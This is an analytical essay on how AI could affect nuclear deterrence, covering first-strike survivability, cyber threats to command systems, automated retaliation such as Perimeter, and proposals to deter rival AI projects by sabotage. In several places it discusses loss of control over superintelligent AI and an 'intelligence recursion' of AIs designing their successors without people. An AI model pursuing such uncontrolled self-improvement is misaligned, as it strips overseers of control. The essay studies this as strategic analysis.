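If AI did somehow make the oceans transparent, navies might move their missile submarines to lakes. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, James Fearon relays the suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could station them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy forces hunting them could not follow.

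### How many survivors are enough?

A first strike can destroy nearly all of a country's launchers and still fail to disarm it. Suppose the country has 100 launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance, *p*, of destroying each one. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
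|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it should expect five to survive and has almost no chance of destroying them all. Even at 99 per cent, at least one probably survives. Since one missile could destroy a city, a leader who wanted to be reasonably safe would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each launcher, far higher than anyone has shown against targets that hide. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes a school of optimists who think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small probability of retaliation is enough.

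The calculation assumes that the launchers' fates are independent, so that missing one doesn't change the attacker's chance of missing the next. In a real attack, many of them could survive or fail together for the same reason. Severed communications are the clearest example. Suppose the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher and also a 10 per cent chance of cutting every link between the leadership and the missile force. The average number of launchers that survive and can receive an order falls only from 5 to 4.5, but the chance that none can retaliate rises from 0.6 per cent to about 10.5 per cent.

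Shared failures can also ruin the attack. If the attacker's software was not trained on a certain kind of camouflage, it may miss every launcher that uses it. In the extreme case, a "95 per cent" system gives the attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none, although the average number of survivors is still five. AI makes correlated failures more likely because one model might identify all the targets and would repeat its mistakes.

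### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence makes a first strike more tempting because the defence only has to stop missiles that survive the strike. Even a defence that would be hopeless against a full attack can therefore make a disarming strike look more feasible. Suppose the attacker destroys 95 per cent of the launchers, each surviving launcher fires one missile, and defences stop 80 per cent of those missiles. Each original launcher then has only a 1 per cent chance of landing a warhead. The attacker has a 37 per cent chance of escaping retaliation altogether, the same as in the 99 per cent row of the table.

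AI might help missile defences distinguish warheads from decoys and assign interceptors, but the obstacles to missile defence are mostly physical. The interceptors the United States relies on to defend large areas cannot engage anything below about 100 kilometres, because the heat at lower altitudes would blind their sensors. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which Russia and China are developing, fly at 40 to 50 kilometres and can change course. Other interceptors work at lower altitudes but protect only small areas, such as an airfield. A defender could also try to hit missiles while their engines are burning, but that phase lasts three to five minutes and usually takes place deep inside the enemy's territory. Fetter and Sankaran know of no workable way to do this against Russia or China.

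Fearon adds that even a perfect missile shield would not stop every kind of nuclear attack. A country that feared such a shield could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, or send them into ports on underwater drones. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of the Poseidon underwater drone. Fearon also notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia for one of its attacks on Russian airfields. That operation, known as Spider's Web, did very expensive damage very cheaply. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst's estimate that a $500 drone could destroy a bomber worth tens of millions.

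Such measures might preserve deterrence, but they would carry serious risks. A bomb hidden in a foreign city is much harder to guard than one in a silo, and its discovery in a crisis could start the war it was meant to prevent. Fearon accepts that the steps states take to restore their ability to retaliate may create new dangers.

### Attacking the command system

An attacker might find it easier to block launch orders than to destroy the weapons. The Modern War Institute at West Point raises the possibility that a superintelligent AI could override an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems. Like the shared failure in the calculation, this would affect many weapons at once, and it could include those on submarines that no sensor could find.

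Nuclear systems have had serious weaknesses. In the 1990s the Pentagon found an electronic back door through which intruders could have sent launch orders to American missile submarines. Fearon mainly proposes "air-gapping" command systems (keeping them off outside networks) and using strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. That would help, but air gaps can fail, as when the Stuxnet attack of 2010 reached an air-gapped Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

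A better objection is that disabling communications would only delay retaliation. If the missiles survived, the victim could repair the links and then launch them. In the meantime, the attacker would still need to overthrow the government or destroy the missiles, and the missiles would be as hard to find as before. Russia's attack on the Viasat satellite network just before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine made many modems unusable, but Ukrainian forces still organised a strong defence.

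Fetter and Sankaran infer from that war that sophisticated cyberattacks may work only once, when nobody expects them. But a first strike only has to work once. The attacker's harder problem is that it can't properly test such a weapon on the enemy's real system in peacetime. Fetter and Sankaran think confidence in cyber weapons is unlikely to lead a government to start a nuclear war, but a government that had already decided to attack might use them to improve its chances.

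### What better AI would not solve

Most of these obstacles concern present or near-future technology, and AI is improving quickly. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction, in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. Fearon's argument answers this worry more directly than these obstacles do, because he meant it to cover superintelligence too.

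He complains that many discussions allow AI any power that the laws of physics do not forbid. If an AI can take control of a command network, and can brainwash the officers when the network turns out to be isolated, no defence is possible. He tries instead to identify things that even a superintelligent system could not do, such as predict a random choice. If a general tosses a coin in private to decide where to send a launcher, the AI cannot predict the result, however intelligent it is, because it does not have the information.

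He also doubts that an AI could know its plan would work. A disarming strike needs thousands of sensors, missiles and people to perform correctly at almost the same moment, against an enemy who is trying to hide, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. An AI could run simulations, but these would depend on guesses about the enemy's equipment and behaviour. A leader who was given a figure of 99.9 per cent would have no way of checking whether the true figure was 95. As the table shows, the attacker would probably escape retaliation at 99.9 per cent but would almost certainly suffer it at 95.

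Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that no computer could solve the problem of sensor fusion well enough for a disarming strike. Sensor fusion means combining readings from many instruments into one picture of where everything is. Geist also argues that the defender can make the problem as hard as it likes by using decoys and other deception, probably with the help of AI.

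His point about deception is more convincing than his point about computational difficulty, because a proof that a problem is hard to solve exactly does not rule out an approximate answer good enough for an attacker. But no computer can work out a launcher's position from data that do not contain it, and false data are easy to produce. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could create fake radio transmissions, with hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. The attacker would have to reject nearly all of the decoys correctly, and the defender needs only a few of its missiles to escape.

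*The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article by Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examines three ways AI might make a disarming first strike possible: finding and destroying all of an enemy's weapons at once, disabling its command networks, and improving missile defence. The title of their later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, accurately summarises their answer.

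Much of that doubt concerns time. Fearon's countermeasures work if the threatened state adopts them, and he concedes that how quickly it did so would depend on politics and organisation. A rival could update its tracking software in a day, much faster than the threatened state could build a fleet of submarines or rearrange its missile force. But the attacker would also have to build new satellites, drones and missiles for the software to direct, and the victim would probably notice at least some of them. A sudden and secret jump to a disarming capability therefore looks unlikely against Russia or the United States, but it is harder to rule out against a country with a few dozen launchers, limited room to hide them and no submarines at sea.

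### A state need only fear a first strike

An attacker needs near certainty that a first strike would work, but a defender will worry long before the attacker has it. If the defender has 100 launchers and an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, about five would survive. Their missiles might hit the attacker's cities, which should deter the attacker, but the prospect of losing 95 launchers could still badly frighten the defender.

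The best reply to those who think a disarming strike is infeasible is that AI could make one look much more promising without ever making it safe to attempt. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, a side's choice depends on what it believes a first strike would achieve, so a false belief can be as dangerous as a true one. Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can really do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

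Secrecy makes such fears hard to calm. A government cannot prove that its software is unable to find a rival's missiles, and showing how the software works would help the rival defeat it. A state might even encourage the fear. Fetter and Sankaran describe how an attacker could disable one part of an enemy's missile defences during a crisis and claim, perhaps falsely, that it could do the same to the enemy's nuclear forces. A state may also mistake ordinary cyber espionage against it for preparation for an attack.

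Governments already worry about disarming strikes, whether or not the United States could carry one out. In a joint statement in 2022, Russia and China denounced American plans to combine global missile defence with precise non-nuclear weapons for "disarming strikes". A commentary in the South China Morning Post warned that American plans to disable North Korean missiles before launch could be destabilising, because North Korea was a new nuclear power that felt acutely vulnerable.

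A state that fears a disarming strike can protect its ability to retaliate instead of putting its forces on hair-trigger alert. It can build more missiles and spread them out, as Lieber told Inside Science, or add decoys and better-protected communications. These measures may feed an arms race, but they give leaders more time in a crisis. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely. He sees a greater danger that each side will come to fear the other's attack during an intense crisis, and he recommends making retaliatory forces more robust.

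Robust forces take years to build, while a government can, within days and at much lower cost, order launch on warning or give field commanders advance authority to fire. A state has time to choose the safer measures if its fear of a disarming strike grows slowly, but it may have only the dangerous ones available if the fear comes suddenly, for example because a rival announces a breakthrough in tracking during a confrontation. This matters most for countries such as North Korea and Pakistan, which have less reason than the United States to be confident that enough of their weapons would survive.

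## Does nuclear deterrence extend to AI-enabled war?

If no attacker can count on destroying its enemy's nuclear forces, nuclear powers can still retaliate against each other in wars fought with AI. Defenders of deterrence conclude that such wars would stay limited, because a leader who expects to lose cities if a war goes too far has the same reason to stop whether soldiers or drones are fighting.

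### The case for restraint

In November 1945 the economist Jacob Viner speculated that governments and their peoples might become determined to avoid war if everyone recognised that it might lead to nuclear strikes. Avey (2023) notes that the record seems to support him. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nuclear-armed states have hardly ever fought each other even with conventional weapons. By the end of the Cold War, scholars had developed the idea into a theory of the "nuclear revolution", which holds that no country can win a war against an enemy able to destroy it in return.

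The theory of nuclear deterrence does not depend on which conventional weapons the two sides have. Militaries have adopted guided missiles, spy satellites and stealth aircraft since 1945, and nuclear deterrence has survived them all. Anyone who thinks AI will be different has to explain how it differs from these earlier technologies.

Leaders also seem to feel the fear that deterrence theory relies on. During a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leadership heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of its citizens. A general who was present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when officers asked him to push a button, and that he asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. The story appears in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

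In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that many warnings about AI assume states will act against their own obvious interests. Militaries, for example, want full control over their most destructive weapons, so they are unlikely to let machines decide whether to launch them.

### Which states would take the risk?

Horowitz does not expect every government to be equally careful. He predicts that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to accept AI that offers speed or endurance at some cost in reliability. His examples are:

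| State | How it sees its position | What Horowitz expects | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Confident that it could retaliate | Little interest in automating core nuclear functions | Senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic |
| Russia | Weaker than the United States in conventional forces, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war | More interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons | The Poseidon underwater drone, and talk of uncrewed bombers |
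| North Korea | Highly vulnerable | More temptation to automate | No known promise to keep humans in control |
| Pakistan | Vulnerable | Possibly the same temptation | Says it supports "meaningful human control" |

Russia fits the prediction less well than it first appears to. It has a huge arsenal and missile submarines, so by the main argument it should be cautious. Horowitz instead attributes its behaviour to its conventional weakness. He also thinks autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may want fewer people between themselves and a launch. If North Korea automated its forces, it would be hard to tell whether vulnerability or autocracy was responsible. Horowitz accepts that only future evidence can answer this question.

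A vulnerable state could also use AI to become more secure. An uncrewed submarine that stayed at sea for months might be harder to destroy than a few launchers on land, so the state would have less reason to fire early. But it would have to trust that the vessel would not malfunction with nuclear weapons on board.

If Horowitz is right, we can expect the most caution from the countries that could most easily survive a mistake, and the least in places like the Korean Peninsula and South Asia, where leaders already have the shortest time to decide.

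### Attackers who might not be caught

The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker expects to be identified. This is rarely a problem with nuclear missiles, because satellites detect launches and forensic scientists can analyse the debris. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warn that AI might make other attacks much harder to trace. Their examples are sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons. An attacker might also use AI to spread disinformation that blames somebody else.

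Nuclear deterrence depends on attribution, although a small chance of retaliation can be enough to deter an attack. Suppose an attack would bring the attacker a gain of 1 and nuclear retaliation would bring it a loss of 1,000. A 0.1 per cent chance of retaliation would then cancel out the gain. But that chance depends on how much proof the victim would demand, and few governments would fire nuclear weapons at a country they thought was 60 per cent likely to be guilty. An attacker who can keep the evidence below the victim's standard of proof therefore faces almost no risk of nuclear retaliation. The victim might accept weaker proof for a milder response, such as sanctions, but if the attacker's loss from sanctions were only 2, it would have to expect at least a 50 per cent chance of them to be deterred.

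An anonymous attack is less useful than this suggests, however. A state usually attacks because it wants something, and its demands reveal that it was responsible. If China's rivals lost their satellites on the morning that China blockaded Taiwan, the attacker would be clear without forensic evidence. Hidden attacks are better suited to weakening a rival slowly, or to a third party that wants two other countries to fight. The third-party attack is the most dangerous for deterrence, because a victim misled by false evidence might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

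### Red lines that nobody has agreed

Deterrence also requires each side to know which acts would bring retaliation. Generous and colleagues ask what the United States would do if China used AI to invent a new strategic weapon and was about to use it against Taiwan. They doubt that anyone knows whether Washington would strike first, or how. It is also unclear how a government would respond to an attack on its data centres, which might be serving a bank, a weapons laboratory and an air-defence network at once.

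They also suggest that states may start conflicts more readily if machines do most of the fighting, because fewer of their own people would die. In RAND's wargame, the Chinese players may have made this mistake by sinking an unmanned ship.

Nuclear red lines were also unclear at first, and the superpowers learned about many of them through confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. Governments could gradually learn each other's limits on AI in the same way, but lessons from one crisis could be out of date by the next because AI systems can change faster than nuclear weapons, which do roughly the same thing for decades. An AI system that is harmless this year may be able to disable a power grid after an update.

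### Escalation that nobody chose

Threats work by influencing decisions, so they cannot deter accidents or misunderstandings. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, applies a 2008 RAND study that distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when a state crosses a line without knowing it, and accidental when it results from an unplanned event, such as a technical fault or a misidentified target. Governments can make inadvertent escalation less likely by explaining their red lines, and accidental escalation less likely by building reliable systems.

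Fear of nuclear war still helps indirectly, because it gives governments a reason to do both. It may also make them keep their forces further apart in a crisis, which leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong. The possibility of accidents therefore does not defeat the case for restraint, but it makes that case depend on how well people can control events.

McClafferty also uses a framework by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia McDonald, who sort nuclear crises by two conditions:

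| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot fully control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak reasons to use nuclear weapons first** | *Stability-instability*: nuclear use is least likely, but smaller wars seem safe | *Brinkmanship*: the danger comes from accidents and misjudgement, and leaders exploit it |
| **Strong reasons to use nuclear weapons first** | *Staircase*: leaders escalate deliberately, one step at a time | *Firestorm*: leaders have reason to strike first and may also lose control |

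People who expect deterrence to limit an AI-enabled war are assuming a crisis in which neither side has a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first and both can control escalation. AI could weaken that control by speeding up the fighting or confusing the signals between the two sides. It could also strengthen the reasons for first use by making nuclear forces look vulnerable to attack. If it did both in the same crisis, deterrence would be much less likely to limit the war.

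### The stability-instability paradox

Even when deterrence works, it can make smaller wars more likely. If both governments are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel free to raid, bomb or shell the other. Political scientists have called this the stability-instability paradox since the 1960s.

The paradox can raise the total risk of nuclear war. Suppose confidence in deterrence halves the chance that a crisis turns nuclear but makes crises three times as common. The yearly risk then rises by half. Drones and cyber tools could raise the risk in this way, since they let a government attack while risking few of its own people.

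### Four days in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best recent test of the paradox. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in the part of Kashmir that India controls. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) gives the background. It was the third time in nine years that a mass killing in Kashmir had led India to use force, and each response went further than the last:

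| Year | Attack in Kashmir | India's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 19 soldiers killed at Uri | Raids across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir |
| 2019 | 40 paramilitary troops killed at Pulwama | An airstrike on undisputed Pakistani territory |
| 2025 | 26 people killed at Pahalgam | Strikes on nine sites, two of them deep in Pakistan's Punjab province |

India struck shortly after midnight on 7 May, using cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time. It avoided military targets and called the strikes "non-escalatory". Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, probably two to four. It then targeted 15 locations in India with drones and, a day later, 36 with missiles and drones, according to NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*. India went on to attack Pakistani radars and air defences. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, also for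 the first time. After American diplomacy, the two countries' directors of military operations agreed a ceasefire over their hotline on the evening of 10 May.

Fewer than 200 people died, and both governments made fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises. Neither side seems to have sent a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace. This supports the view that nuclear powers can fight with drones and precision missiles and still stop the fighting.

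But the other half of the paradox seems equally evident. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from India and Pakistan. She concludes that both sides took greater risks with conventional weapons because they saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control escalation. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* interprets India's larger response in the same way.

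People interviewed after a ceasefire may exaggerate how much control they felt during the crisis, because they know it ended without disaster. India had other reasons to hit harder than before, including public anger and better weapons. India and Pakistan also fought a much larger war in 1971, before either had a nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons may have both encouraged the recent clashes and prevented something worse.

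The most worrying strike hit Nur Khan, an air base near Islamabad. BusinessWorld reported that the base is just over a mile from the military body that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. Pakistan's foreign minister said the attack left his country no option but to retaliate. Christopher Clary, the political scientist who wrote *Four Days in May*, said that Pakistan may have found the strike more dangerous than India intended. He warned both countries not to conclude that they could fight without risking nuclear war.

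The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-made targeting plans could hit nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation, and cites India's conduct in 2025 as an example. The reports about Nur Khan support the concern about where strikes could land, but they do not establish that AI chose the target, and people can order such a strike without AI. AI would increase the danger if it proposed hundreds of targets a day and nobody checked what was near each one.

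India and Pakistan also had help that other nuclear powers might lack. Clary found that the United States played a major role in managing the crisis, especially in its final hours, and that no other outsider was as effective. It is hard to think of a country that could do the same in a war between the United States and China.

### Why deterrence can reward automation

The case for restraint assumes that leaders want to stay in control, but Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" works by giving up some control. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader can more credibly raise the risk of an unwanted war slightly, for example by sending warships into a crowded strait.

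A machine that will retaliate whatever its owners feel at the last moment can also make a threat believable, because an enemy gains nothing by hoping that they will lose their nerve. Schelling imagined such a device as a "little black box". According to an article in War on the Rocks, he reasoned that the more automatic the response, the less reason an enemy has to test it in a long war of nerves. Deterrence should make a government cautious, but it could therefore also give it a reason to automate its nuclear forces.

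Automatic retaliation loses its benefit as a deterrent if the machine launches by mistake too often. Suppose that an enemy has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in any year while people control the response, and that automatic retaliation would cut this to 0.05 per cent. If both kinds of war are equally bad, the machine reduces the total danger only if its own chance of launching by mistake is below 0.05 per cent a year, or about once in 2,000 years. No one could demonstrate such reliability by testing, and an enemy might find ways to trigger the system on purpose.

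The enemy also has to know that the machine exists. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but the attack comes a few days before the Soviets plan to announce it.

### What the Soviet Union built

Real Soviet officials considered something similar. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw military industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee, complained in an internal document that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. Leaders would have switched it on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces the passage and says the Soviet Union never built the system.

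Many people confuse Belyakov's proposal with Perimeter. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes Perimeter as part of a procedure that Soviet designers developed to avoid relying on early warning. In peacetime, the forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If a warning seemed serious, leaders could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. They would then normally wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before deciding what to do.

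Perimeter covered the possibility that the leaders would be dead by then. A reserve command post could order retaliation if it had received the preliminary command, detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's main command centre. Nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the officers there had. But according to Podvig, the leadership did not support a fully automatic mode, and the system never operated in one.

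Two people who worked on Perimeter, including Colonel Valery Yarynich, told Wired in 2009 that it was meant to restrain their own side (quoted in Warfare Sims' *Perimeter, again*). A leader who knew that retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. If that is right, partial automation made the Soviet Union more patient, which agrees with Horowitz's view that confidence in retaliation leads to caution. Podvig gives further support, citing a Soviet document which estimated that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an American attack but that these could still destroy 80 targets, so planners who accepted such losses did not need to fire first.

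### A dead hand for the United States

The Soviet system, often called the "Dead Hand", inspired an American proposal. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. They cited cruise missiles that are hard to see on radar and hypersonic ones that might arrive six minutes after launch.

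Lowther and McGiffin considered three conventional remedies. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place its own missiles close to its rivals, so that they would feel the same danger and agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in each and offered AI as a fourth option. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, then select and direct the appropriate response. It would go well beyond Perimeter because it would assess the incoming attack itself.

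They admitted that AI was "no panacea" and could not learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns the board game Go. They said they mainly wanted Washington to face the problem, whichever remedy it chose.

O'Brien's reply a few weeks later, *Whither Skynet?* (2019), disputed the problem itself. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives a president more time to decide. The Poseidon drone travels by sea and cannot reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades.

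O'Brien also doubted that AI could handle the evidence in a nuclear crisis. Unlike in Go, where every piece is visible, the enemy plants false information, and fighting destroys the sensors and networks that feed the system. He suggested cheaper ways to protect the chain of command, such as mobile command posts, or sealed instructions on missile submarines for use if the government is destroyed.

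O'Brien has the much stronger argument. Lowther and McGiffin objected to absorbing a first strike because many Americans would die in it, but an automatic launch would not save them, because retaliation does not stop missiles already in the air. The proposal would mainly ensure that the other side suffered too, and American submarines at sea already do that. The United States has since promised to keep a human in the loop, as Horowitz's argument implies a country with secure forces would.

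### Deterrence or luck?

How reassuring nuclear deterrence is depends partly on why it has lasted. Weiner (2023) describes a common story in which the system "fails safe" because technical safeguards work and calmer judgment prevails when something goes wrong. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues instead that the world was lucky in some cases.

The argument for luck draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. In 1984, Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex (their parts interact in unforeseen ways) and tightly coupled (one failure quickly leads to another). Scott Sagan tested this theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls and concluded that the theory explained them better than more optimistic theories did.

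In one of Sagan's cases, from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear. He shot at it and raised the alarm against saboteurs. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The alarm was meant to make the base safer, and Sagan thought adding safeguards could create new dangers of this kind.

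Soviet forces had similar scares. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site ran a training program that simulated a missile attack from China, to impress a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. A command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake.

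The record of nuclear false alarms can be read as evidence of luck, because there were so many, or of effective safeguards, because people caught them. Suppose there have been ten independent close calls. If each had a 50 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 0.1 per cent, so we can more or less rule that out. If the risk each time was 10 per cent, the chance of surviving all ten would be 35 per cent, and if it was 1 per cent, 90 per cent. Someone who initially thought a 10 per cent risk and a 1 per cent risk equally likely should now favour the lower one, but only by about 72 to 28. The record therefore rules out extreme pessimism but doesn't show that the danger was small.

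Horowitz notes that the dispute over why accidental war has not happened affects how we should judge military AI. If luck prevented it, adding complicated software to nuclear systems is inherently risky, but if planning and training did, they may be able to manage AI as well.

Podvig's explanation is more useful than either general answer because it identifies what kept Soviet false alarms from becoming launches. The Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions before it retaliated. Its officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, so a sudden attack seemed implausible. They also knew their warning systems often went wrong. Podvig does not think such factors can remove the danger entirely.

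AI could weaken all three. Russia's doctrine has mentioned launching on warning since 2020, and fear of losing its forces or communications to AI-enabled attacks would make that option more attractive. Very fast conventional fighting would give officers less time to notice that a crisis had begun, which would make a sudden attack seem more plausible. Soviet officers also dismissed alarms partly because their equipment was unreliable, and people tend to be less alert when they use a more accurate machine.

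## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so it does not stop a rival from developing AI that might later weaken that deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will sabotage any rival's bid to dominate the world through AI, and that fear of sabotage could deter them all from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt once ran Google; and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

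### What the threat consists of

Suppose one country is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. If that country keeps control of the AI, it may be able to overpower everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. A rival that believes this has a reason to stop the project, whichever outcome it expects.

The rival would begin with espionage, to learn how far the project had got. It could then secretly interfere with a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

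Hendrycks and his co-authors think this partly describes the current situation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and that cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on it. The targets are also exposed. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to bury. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. In the TIME opinion article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposal's backers predict that MAIM will become the "default regime" as governments recognise the possibility.

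They recommend this kind of deterrence as well as forecasting it. They say governments should tell each other what they would not tolerate, agree on inspections, and avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. The forecast could be wrong even if the recommendation is good, or the reverse. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper blurred the two, and criticise only the forecast.

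### What a deterrent threat needs

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it, expects to be caught in time, and believes that the threatening state can and will act. It must also believe that it will be safe if it complies. David Abecassis sets out a similar but longer checklist in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Nuclear retaliation meets these conditions much better than sabotage does:

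| Condition | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | Disputed, because AI improves gradually |
| Detection in time | Satellites can see a launch within about a minute | Spies have to judge what a company's unreleased software can do |
| Ability to act | Surviving missiles can destroy cities | Attacks can cause delay, but may not stop the project |
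| Credibility | The victim has already suffered a nuclear attack | The saboteur must attack a nuclear power that has not attacked it |
| Safety for those who comply | A state that does not attack has little to fear if both sides have secure forces | A state that stops may find that its rival secretly continued |

Hendrycks and Khoja regard this comparison as unfair because nuclear deterrence punishes an attack that has already happened, whereas MAIM would prevent something from being built. They liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that nuclear deterrence has worked even though real conditions have often fit its textbook assumptions poorly. Strategists have long disagreed about how much deterrence requires. Ford (2026) describes how the theorist Keith Payne divides them into an "easy" school, which holds that stable mutual deterrence is simple to achieve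 and fairly reliable, and a "difficult" school. Hendrycks and Khoja are close to the "easy" school.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI programmes, need not copy nuclear deterrence. But Iran's nuclear programme is not a very encouraging precedent. American and Israeli strikes damaged Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a much larger war began eight months later. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

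### Red lines and detection

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs do AI research without people and design their own successors. They consider this the most likely way for a country to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and a likely way to lose control of AI.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. A company might use AI to write software without supervision as part of its ordinary business, then switch the same system to AI research. Rivals would have little time to notice the change and respond. The company could also approach the line gradually, with each new model speeding up its researchers a little more than the last, so that no single step seemed worth a confrontation. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make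 a model more capable after its main training.

Events since 2025 support him on this point. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of such a feedback loop were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in building AI. Yet it would be hard to say when a rival should have objected.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. This answers the claim that vague threats never work. But everyone notices a blackout and the attacker knows that it caused one, whereas a company moving towards automated research may not know when it has crossed the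 line.

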